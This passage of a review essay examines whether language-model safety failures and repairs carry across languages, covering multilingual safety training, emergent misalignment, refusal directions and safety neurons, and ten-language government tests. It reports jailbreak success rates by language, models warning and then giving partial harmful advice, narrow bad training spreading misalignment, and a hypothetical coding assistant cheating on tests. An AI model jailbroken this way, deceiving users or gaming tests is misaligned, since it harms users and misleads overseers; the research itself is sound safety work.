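Neuwinger and colleagues also rewrote some requests to include real groups, institutions and events from each culture. In languages that training had not covered, harmful answers to these requests fell from 13.7 to 0.1 per cent on Apertus and from 10.5 to 1.3 per cent on Llama. Because the models had not trained in those languages, this is better evidence than the Aya experiment that a fix for local harm can carry over from one culture to another.

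Still, every request derives from an English original. A request to praise a violent movement remains recognisably harmful when the movement's name changes, so a model can refuse it without knowing much about the place. The Rwandan use of the word for cockroach is different, because the rest of the sentence may contain nothing alarming.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, worked with eleven cultures, which they defined by language, including Bengali, Japanese, Portuguese and American English. None was from sub-Saharan Africa. Seven students from each culture checked the test questions, and annotators from different cultures judged answers to supply preferences for training. The share of harmful answers from one small model, Mistral's 7B, fell from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent. Because the feedback came from many cultures together, we can't tell from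 this result whether Bengali judgements alone would have helped Korean users.

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (February 2026) drew on this work in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* to argue that safety does not carry over from one language to another by default. They also describe an experiment in which corrections made in English to facts inside a model often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. They warn that such patches may be "English-only upgrades".

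*CARE* (2025) compared preference data about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture with general preference sets 3 to 17 times as large. The smaller cultural sets improved the models' cultural awareness more. Cultural awareness involves knowledge as well as safety, and there is no obvious reason why knowledge of Japanese customs would transfer to Arab ones. This is some evidence that one part of alignment is separable by region, even if refusal is mostly shared.

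If a company repairs a model's safety failures in Hausa and sends the repair to everyone, people who never use Hausa may also get a less useful model. After the training by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo refused 19.8 per cent of non-English requests that were harmless but resembled harmful ones, up from 2.7 per cent. These figures probably overstate the problem, because human raters agreed that the "harmless" requests were harmless only 65 per cent of the time, and Apertus refused fewer harmless requests than before. But the same training lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 84.0 to 68.5 per cent. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, simple imitation training cut Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test from 48.2 to 17.7 per cent, while self-distillation left it almost unchanged.

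Later fine-tuning may also undo repairs. A company in Nairobi that fine-tunes a repaired model on harmless local text may lose some of the safety training without noticing. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) translated the same harmless data into several languages and found that training on it weakened safety by very different amounts. Some models kept refusing harmful requests in English but complied more often in other languages, so a test in English, the easiest check for the Nairobi company, could miss the damage. Tests of general ability could miss it too, because the loss of safety had little connection with the loss of skill.

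### Faults that spread from narrow training

All these experiments try to spread good behaviour. A separate line of research began with the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may go on to endorse extremist politics.

This is indirect evidence for the shared-failure claim. If one small fault in the training data can disturb a model's behaviour everywhere, its good and bad behaviour in different settings must have something in common, and one small repair might also work everywhere.

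In May 2026, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested both halves of this idea in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), and each of the twelve combinations had its own training set with a good and a bad answer to every request. They trained a model on the bad answers from one combination and then tested it on all twelve.

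Misalignment spread widely, but it followed the task more closely than the subject. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, but was less likely to misbehave when asked for criticism. Retraining a misaligned model on good answers from almost any combination of task and subject usually reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

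This result seems to support the shared-failure claim because it suggests that a repair need not match the fault. However, the models had extensive safety training before the group made them misaligned, and the group suggests that this may be why alignment came back so easily. The good examples may only have restored behavior the models had already learned, and a model that never learned to be safe in Igala has no such behavior to restore.

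The repair may also be shallower than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on repeated rounds of bad, good and bad financial advice. About 40 good examples made the misalignment collapse, and the model then resisted a further round of bad advice. But the good answers were considerably longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

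Rao and colleagues worked with one model and mainly one subject, so their results do not overturn the pattern in the grid, which held across three families of models. They do give good reason to check the length and style of the examples before concluding that a quick repair has deeply changed a model's behavior. The multilingual experiments need the same check, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a helpful answer.

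Nobody knows why narrow training spreads so far. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so the explanations cannot yet be tested against one another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes a fairly simple one. The closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the worse the retrained model behaved. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that behaviour improved with every step away from the training data. Researchers disagree about whether different models share one internal pattern of misalignment, and this paper found no shared pattern.

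These experiments vary the subject and the task, but not the country, the language or what people want. Success in carrying a repair from medicine to sport is therefore weak evidence that a repair would carry over from Kenya to Peru. In a direct test, researchers would train a model to give bad advice to Kenyan patients, retrain it on good advice to Peruvian patients, and check whether its advice to Kenyans became sound again. If the explanation based on distance is right, the result would depend on how similarly the model processes the two sets of requests, and a shared language could matter more than a shared continent.

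## What studies of model internals show about shared safeguards

Counting harmful answers shows whether a safeguard carries over to another language, but not why. A model that answers a dangerous question in Hausa may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected the danger and answered anyway. Researchers can partly tell these cases apart by examining the calculations inside the model. If the model uses the same safeguard in every language, one repair might work for all of them, but separate safeguards would each need their own repair.

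### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these activations while it processes a request.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, recorded activations for harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. For each language they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

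r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result r is another list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from harmless requests to harmful ones. Researchers call it the refusal direction because adding it to a model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse.

The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most of the languages. Directions calculated from German or Thai worked about as well. This is good evidence that refusal is not tied to English.

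But the title limits the finding to "safety-aligned" languages, in which the model already refuses reliably. The exception was Yoruba, in which the three main models complied with 57 to 83 per cent of harmful requests. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, notes that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova therefore repeated the work in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests a model complied with before and after researchers added the English direction.

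| Language | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24 | 1 |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 88 | 41 |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 92 | 43 |
| Yoruba | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 58 | 28 |

The English direction clearly has an effect in every one of these languages. Measured in percentage points, it helped Tajik speakers more than Belarusian speakers, because there was more room for improvement in Tajik. But a safeguard that still lets through two requests in five offers limited protection.

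Part of the trouble may be the layer at which researchers apply the correction. Ivanova worked at layer 30, where the English signal is clearest, but the Bashkir direction there had almost nothing in common with the English one. The Bashkir direction was closer to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was closer at around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova calls the alignment "layer-shifted rather than absent". A correction at those other layers might work better, but this would need to be tested.

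Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusals in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik. If a model hardly ever refuses in a language, there is little refusal to measure or transfer to other languages. Similarly, in the training experiments, safety training in Slovenian protected English speakers much less than training in English did.

Ivanova tested a single model with machine-translated requests, and checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. This check was weakest for Bashkir, so some Bashkir requests may have lost their harmful meaning in translation or become hard to follow.

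### Neurons that several languages use

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that produce refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked a model's neurons, which in their study are single rows or columns of its weights, by how much each affected the processing of harmful requests. They then discarded those that mattered just as much for ordinary requests. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of all neurons remained on the list for both English and another language. The model was safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English.

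The group then retrained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5 per cent of the weights, on 802 harmful requests with safe replies, in English and translation. On one set of test requests, the success rate of attacks in Bengali on Llama 3.1 fell from 65.7 to 6.0 per cent. When the group left Bengali out of the training, attacks in Bengali succeeded 13 to 15 per cent of the time on two test sets, compared with 66 to 73 per cent before retraining.

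The group's comparisons suggest that strengthening the English safeguard alone does not protect everyone. Training on only English examples cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama from 30.2 to 7.2 per cent, but raised it on Gemma from 7.8 to 42.9 per cent. When the group included the translated examples, both rates fell below 0.4 per cent. The neurons may be shared, but the training still needed examples in several languages to connect those languages to them.

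The choice of neurons also mattered less in Llama than the headline result suggests. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the translated examples cut the success rate from 30.2 to 5.2 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the examples. The choice mattered more in Qwen3, where training random neurons cut the rate from 15.6 to 9.6 per cent and training the safety neurons cut it to 1.1 per cent.

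In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for pathways, which are links between safety neurons in successive layers. They noticed that a model could answer a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and then comply with a harmful request in the same language, so poor comprehension could not fully explain its compliance. They proposed that harmful requests in weaker languages fail to reach the pathways that lead to refusal. Strengthening those pathways reduced the success rate of Swahili attacks on Llama from 48.6 to 1.4 per cent on one benchmark and from 37.8 to 5.7 per cent on another. Their controls gave results similar to those of Zhang and colleagues. In Llama, training randomly chosen pathways achieved most of the improvement. In Qwen3, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 28.1 to 26.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 14.4 to 6.9 per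 cent on the other, while training the safety pathways lowered it to 8.3 and 1.8 per cent.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) found that amplifying English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but that low-resource languages shared fewer of those neurons. For these languages, amplification mostly strengthens a signal that points in the wrong direction. They therefore calculated a small change to the weights that turns the signal towards the English pattern. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this change reduced unsafe answers to the same 313 requests from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. In two small Llama models, unsafe answers in Hebrew increased slightly.

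Zhang and colleagues searched for safety neurons in attention, the part of the model that passes information between words, while the other two groups searched the blocks that process each word separately. All three groups found some. The safeguard may well be spread through the model, in which case "the shared neurons" refers only to the part of it that a given method finds.

### English as an unusual case

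*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) reports a less English-centred result using a different method, sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that break activations down into many simpler features, each active for only some inputs. The study covered three models in eight languages and compared the five features in each layer that best predicted harmful answers, and the five that best predicted safe ones.

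The overlap between languages depended heavily on the model. In the last third of Qwen2.5's layers, Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.52 in the features that predicted harmful answers, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. English was the most isolated language in all three models, and in these late layers its overlap with any other language never exceeded 0.13. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models rely on an English safeguard for all other languages. However, five features per layer is a coarse sample, and a different cut-off might give different results.

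If the result holds, a tester may learn more about a model's behavior in Vietnamese from a fault found in Indonesian than from one found in English. That supports work outside English, but the languages that share features, such as Arabic and Russian, don't form ordinary regions.

The same study found that reducing harmful answers in a language can also make a model use that language less. Reducing the activity of features linked to harmful answers in Hindi led to fewer such answers in all three models. Gemma kept replying in Hindi, but the share of Hindi in Llama's and Qwen's replies dropped substantially. Replacing Vietnamese safety-related features with Chinese ones in Vietnamese conversations lowered Qwen's rate of harmful answers by 4 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of Vietnamese in its text by 61 points. Qwen's safety features were closely entangled with the features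 that identify the language, so changing one set also changed the other.

### Four African languages

The strongest evidence against a shared safeguard comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They prepared harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting machine translations and then rewriting them to suit local settings. For each language they calculated a direction from harmless to harmful questions and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

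retained share = (r_English · r_local) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The share is 100 per cent if the local arrow has the same direction and length as the English one. It is low if the local arrow is short or points in a different direction, and negative if it points partly the opposite way.

In layer 16 of three models, the retained share was below 10 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 per cent. Swahili in Mistral scored −7 per cent, so the Llama result is weak evidence about Swahili itself. The figure for the literal translations was negative in half of the combinations.

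Local wording did not explain the failure. Within each language, the directions for the literal and rewritten questions were almost the same, and both were far from the English direction. The models' estimated probability of beginning a reply with a standard refusal averaged about 1 per cent for both kinds of question.

Oppong and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. It is correlational, since they measured activations without changing them. The models break Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the measurement before any safeguard is involved. The study also had no comparison language with a moderate amount of text and reliable refusals, which would help to distinguish a broken link to the safeguard from a safeguard that was never there.

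### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested whether models fail to recognise harm in low-resource languages or recognise it but fail to act on it. They studied 23 languages and three models of seven to nine billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

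The group calculated a single direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far it lay along that direction. They then measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one in the same language, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even for the weakest low-resource ones. The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, though they often did not refuse the harmful requests. In low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

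This can reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless English requests score about 0, harmful ones score about 10, and a model refuses anything above 5. In Hausa, harmless requests also score about 0, but harmful ones score only about 2. If scores vary little around these averages, they still separate almost every harmful Hausa request from the harmless ones, even though the model refuses none of the harmful ones. Comparing only the size of the gap between harmful and harmless scores, which is a fifth as large in Hausa as in English, would suggest that the signal almost completely fails to transfer.

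This explanation does not account for the negative figures. In Llama, the Amharic direction that Oppong and colleagues found pointed slightly away from the English one, which means that harmful Amharic questions scored lower on average along the English direction than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite order. The two groups used different requests and measured different layers of Llama (16 and 10), and one took its direction from English while the other used ten languages. Ivanova's results suggest that the choice of layer could matter a good deal. Applying both measures to the same requests would show how much of the disagreement is real.

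Even simple counts of refusals depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues translated replies into English for an automatic classifier and found that Gemma complied with 57 per cent of harmful Yoruba requests. Aziz and colleagues extended the same dataset, used an OpenAI model as the judge, and found that Gemma failed to refuse 33 per cent. They say their judge tends to label replies as refusals when they are not. The 24-point gap between the two counts is as large as some of the improvements these papers report.

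Larger models seem to comply with somewhat fewer harmful requests. With the same dataset and classifier, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 complied with 61.5 per cent of harmful Yoruba requests, compared with 74.0 per cent for the seven-billion version. In English the rates were 4.9 and 9.6 per cent respectively, so the gap between the languages remained wide in both models. None of the eight studies covers a model above 14 billion parameters. The systems most people use are probably far larger and have more multilingual training, so they may behave differently.

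### A shared signal that needs local adjustment

Aziz and colleagues used their diagnosis to develop a fix that requires no retraining. A small classifier scores each request inside the model. If the score passes a threshold, the method strengthens the signal for harm, which makes the model more likely to refuse. They first set the threshold using only high-resource languages, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the local language. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages. Higher is better, and a model that refused everything would score zero.

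| Model | No repair | High-resource languages only | With 64 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

In Gemma and Qwen, a repair designed entirely in languages such as English and Japanese produced most of the improvement. In Llama, it made matters worse until the group added local examples. The languages may therefore share a signal but need different thresholds, and a developer who knows only that the cause is shared cannot tell whether a given model will need local examples. A small team could prepare the 64 requests used here in a few days.

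The remaining failures also had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken about 94 per cent of the harmful requests that still got through for harmless ones, so a better threshold might catch them. In Qwen, the classifier had recognised about 68 per cent of such requests as harmful, but strengthening the signal still did not produce a refusal. Even after the repair, Qwen refused only 32 per cent of harmful Amharic requests. A team in Addis Ababa would need a different remedy for Qwen than for Gemma. This is a difficulty for separability as well as for the shared-failure claim, because the repair depends at least as much on the model as on the place.

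Some of the adjustment carries over between low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues calibrated the classifier on one of the six languages and tested it on the others, scoring its accuracy from 0 to 1. In Gemma, the average score was 0.91 both in the calibration language and in the other five. The score dropped from 0.84 to 0.79 in Qwen and from 0.80 to 0.63 in Llama. For Gemma, work in Yoruba would therefore help Khmer speakers almost as much as Yoruba speakers. Of the results from inside the models, this one comes closest to supporting the repair reading of the claim.

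It also extended, in part, to local harms. On IndoSafety, a set of requests that reflect Indonesian culture, the best Gemma classifier was about 90 per cent accurate, counting harmful and harmless requests equally. A Llama classifier was 56 per cent accurate, little better than guessing, and reached 71 per cent after one local example of each kind.

Such repairs require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues warn that using English as the anchor may impose English-speaking norms on other cultures. The risk is greatest for requests that people in different places want answered differently, because a repair that copies the English pattern also copies English judgements about what to refuse.

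### Deception and reward hacking

All eight studies concern refusal, and none measures deception or reward hacking, although much of Ireri and colleagues' argument depends on reward hacking. Refusal is unusually easy to study inside a model. A request is harmful or harmless before the model replies, so researchers can collect hundreds of labelled examples and translate them. Deception is harder to study because an answer is deceptive only if the model has better information than it gives, and a tester has to establish that separately for each question. Reward hacking depends on how somebody scores a task, which may not appear in the text.

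Refusal and reward hacking also arise differently. Developers train models to refuse on purpose, mostly in a few languages, and these studies show that refusal weakens in languages with little of that training. Training produces reward hacking by accident, so it may not weaken at the same rate. A coding assistant that has learned to cheat on tests might cheat just as readily when its instructions are in Swahili, since the code and the tests are the same. If so, Swahili speakers would get weaker safeguards with no reduction in the model's bad habits.

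Researchers could test this with the same tools. They could compare a model's activations when it answers honestly in English with its activations when it gives a false answer despite having the correct information. They could then calculate a direction from the difference and check whether it also separates honest from dishonest answers in Swahili. A positive result would support the shared-failure claim more directly than any of the work on refusal does.

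## Joint tests by government institutes in ten languages

Automated judges produced most of the refusal figures in the training experiments and the studies of model internals, and different judges' counts can differ widely. In early 2025 several governments ran a safety test in ten languages and had speakers of each language check the automated judge's verdicts.

They did this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan and colleagues list three joint exercises published by the network: a pilot in November 2024, the multilingual test in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. They found no later exercises.

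### One method for ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual test in full. The institutes used machine and human translation to turn 699 prompts from three existing safety tests into more than 6,000 new ones. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking, which means manipulating a model into ignoring its rules.

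Singapore led the exercise and sent the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. People then reviewed the replies using a guide that Singapore had written, and their verdict counted wherever they disagreed with the third model. Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili replies, for example, and Canada's reviewed those in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The models appear in the published results only as A and B, so the results are of little use to a health ministry choosing between them.

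### Results by language and harm

On average, reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of Model A's replies and 73.7 per cent of Model B's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but for both models they were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English level in every language.

This gap is much smaller than the one *LSR* measured in Hausa, Igbo and Igala, but the two results do not really conflict. Kiswahili was the only African language in the joint test, and it has far more text than Igala. Some of the prompts were also harmless. The Cantonese and Farsi reviewers worked with smaller sets that left out jailbreaking, the hardest category. The joint test is therefore weak evidence that safeguards hold in languages with very little text.

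Models performed worst on jailbreaking in every language in which it was tested, and they resisted it less well outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. The Japanese team found that manipulation succeeded against one model in 63.7 per cent of attempts in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, and against the other in 33 and 23 per cent. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which a model replied differently in Korean and English. Manipulation worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so scarcity of text can't fully explain the difference.

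The choice of model also mattered. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores on the same kind of harm differed by up to 31 percentage points, about twice the largest overall gap between any language and English.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, Model A scored about 8 per cent lower in English than in its best other language, and Model B about 14 per cent lower. This is a good example of the shared-failure claim, read as a claim about finding failures, because testing in other languages revealed a weakness that affects English speakers. Averages could also hide differences between languages. French and English scores were only about one point apart overall, but both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on one set of questions about private information and 8 to 10 points higher in English on jailbreaking.

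### What the local reviewers noticed

Reviewers in several countries reported that a model would warn that a request was illegal or unethical and then give part of the harmful advice anyway. This happened in Cantonese, English, French, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. For instance, when a French-speaking user asked how to take the security tag off a shirt so that it would not set off a shop's alarms, the model warned that this could be illegal and then listed ways to do it.

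This habit is the exercise's best evidence for a shared failure, since reviewers found it in very different languages. The reviewers discussed their definitions with one another throughout, so their reports are not fully independent. Nobody retrained either model, so the exercise doesn't show whether a correction in Kiswahili would also stop the habit in French.

Other problems were easier to notice for someone who knew the language. The models often didn't reply in the user's language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin. One model answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. Such a reply may be safe, but it is little evidence of whether the model can refuse properly in Telugu, and it may be useless to the person who asked.

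Many Telugu replies counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. The Canadian team thought the safest answer to most of these prompts would have been that the model did not understand the language, but the models hardly ever gave that answer.

Refusals also took different forms. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt "I cannot", which the reviewers linked to local ideas of politeness. A Farsi refusal often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative. This may suit Farsi speakers, but it can weaken the message. When a prompt suggested denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only mildly. Both replies counted as acceptable under the common rules. Farsi speakers would have to be asked whether they wanted the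 gentler answer.

### Where the automated judge went wrong

The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The amount of training data in a language is a poor guide to where a judge will fail. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, drew attention to Telugu and Farsi as languages with less training data. But disagreement was highest in Japanese, and Kiswahili, which also has less training data, was among the four languages where it was lowest.

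These rates also overstate how well the judge did its most important job, which was catching unacceptable replies. The Japanese team published a full breakdown of 400 replies from each model. For the first model, the judge and the people agreed on acceptability 90 per cent of the time, yet the judge caught only 41 of the 81 replies that people found unacceptable. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected a reply that people accepted. In Japanese, then, a tester could trust its rejections, but the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable replies across the two models.

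The true gap may be wider, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked.

The judge often accepted a reply because it opened with a warning. It also missed most Farsi refusals that came after the start of a reply, and it recorded "no refusal" for a Kiswahili reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). It gave different verdicts on two versions of a ballad about a gunman defending his town, one in English with a hero named Caleb and one in Farsi with a hero with an Afghan name.

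People made mistakes as well. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. Farsi and Telugu each had only one reviewer. Vij and colleagues list the shortage of reviewers and the single run per language among the exercise's limits. Singapore had repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and judged the results consistent, but nobody checked consistency in Kiswahili or Telugu. The two models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

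### Translation and local law

Literal translation sometimes changed the test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which made the request sound much more innocent. The Canadian team also pointed out that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright used a T. S. Eliot poem whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A refusal that is right in one country may therefore be needlessly strict in another, which is a small real-world example of the loss that Ben-David and colleagues call λ.

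Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each language and culture. They also acknowledge that prompts are hard to make equivalent across languages, even when testers rewrite them from scratch. The better a test fits Nairobi, the harder it is to compare with one that fits Tokyo, and without comparable tests, testers can't tell whether the same failure occurs in both.

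Both sides of the argument can cite the joint tests. The institutes used the same harm categories, guide and testing platform in ten languages, and this common method helped them find failures in every one, which would be hard to explain if alignment problems were entirely separate. But they needed local people to translate the prompts, interpret the replies and correct the judge, so the common method didn't let Singapore do Kenya's share of the work.

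### The same questions for AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, including the ten that Kenya wrote. The languages were the same as in the earlier test, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The tested models were also different, so the comparison in the table is only rough.

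| | Chat test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average share of acceptable results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | about 46% and 23% |
| Range across languages, by model | above 80% and above 60% | 33–57% and 14–35% |
| Disagreement between judge and people | up to 18.9% | 15–36% and 23–41% (two judges) |

Agents did marginally better in English than in the other languages overall, but this held for only one of the two models. No language was consistently the safest across risks. Agents did badly in every language, so English speakers share the main problem, which was much larger than the average gap between English and the other languages.

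However, the scores count both dangerous behaviour and inability to complete a task as failures. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of harmless tasks because they could not complete them. Mistakes in translating the tools caused some failures in other languages. Each result also comes from a single run, and a difference of 2 per cent amounts to about three tasks.

The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that no Indian institute took part in the Telugu and Hindi tests, because India does not belong to the network. They also found that neither Canada nor Kenya is recorded as running the models in any of the three exercises, so national income alone can't explain Kenya's limited role. The published records do not show whether either country chose not to run them.

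### Guidance from governments and companies

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells testers to check automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample and to run each item several times, which would address two weaknesses of the multilingual exercise. But it leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, which are the kinds of test that bear most directly on alignment.

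According to Britain's AI Security Institute, the network's members also agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they have not settled how. For a clinic in Kigali, the system would include any filters, translation tools and medical records connected to the model, and some of these could differ between countries.

Singapore has also looked for harms that an English-language test would probably miss. In November and December 2024, its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. More than 350 participants in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on “Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages”*. They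 got the models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in the regional languages, including ethnic, geographic and gender biases that particular communities face. The total shows that local testers can find many stereotypes, but it is not a failure rate. It also leaves open whether removing a stereotype about one community would affect those about others.

Companies have begun to draw similar conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harms that people everywhere want to prevent. Even for these, the Forum holds that translating English tests is not enough. It recommends validating automated judges separately for each language and culture, and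 reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as a single score.

Part of the Forum's reason is that the danger of an answer depends on where the user is. In a country with weak controls on biological materials, an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. So even a global harm can call for more caution in one place than in another.

Because attackers can choose whichever language has the weakest safeguards, the Forum wants tests of resistance to manipulation to cover more languages than tests of ability do. By this argument, a company has reason to pay for testing in a language even if few of its customers speak it.

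The Forum would cover the world's more than 7,000 languages in tiers, with full tests for the highest-priority languages and a minimum safety standard for those with little text. Each full test would need people who are fluent in the language and expert in the weapon or type of attack, and few people are both. Some test questions are dangerous, and export-control laws may restrict who can see them. A Kenyan team well placed to write a test in Kiswahili might therefore be unable to see the English original.

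## Studies of harm and use in particular places

The joint tests measured what models write in ten languages, but nobody studied what people in a clinic or a school did with the replies. The case for separability is strongest for the effects of use, because a model that behaves the same way in two places may help people in one and harm them in the other.

### Model risk and deployment risk

António Guterres took the opposite view in his Geneva speech. He promised that safety would follow the technology from country to country once governments agreed on testing and responsibility. Without such agreement, he said, incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody (UN India, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026).

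Orembo, who serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, replied that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon, from deployment risks, which come from how a system in use interacts with the institution using it and the society around it. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers without anyone noticing and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal.

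Her best argument is that safety rules assume institutions that some places lack. A company's transparency report is a reasonable safeguard where journalists read it, a regulator can investigate and a court can order compensation, but it protects nobody where none of them can act. Guterres could answer that his speech includes assigning responsibility among its conditions, but two governments can agree on who is responsible for a harm when only one has courts able to enforce the agreement.

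### The same loss in Kenya and Britain

The terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure help show what this disagreement is about. Model risk is mostly about the hazard, while deployment risk also depends on vulnerability and exposure.

Ireri and colleagues imagine a 200-billion-dollar loss, which would be about 6 per cent of Britain's yearly output but 150 per cent of Kenya's. Kenya would also find it much harder to recover. Britain could spend its 175 billion dollars of reserves and borrow the rest, and insurers would cover a good part of the damage. Kenya has only 10 billion in reserves, so its currency might collapse, and it would probably need an international bailout lasting decades. The hazard could be the same AI failure in both countries, but Kenya's small reserves are a vulnerability, and its exposure depends on how much of its economy relies on the system that failed.

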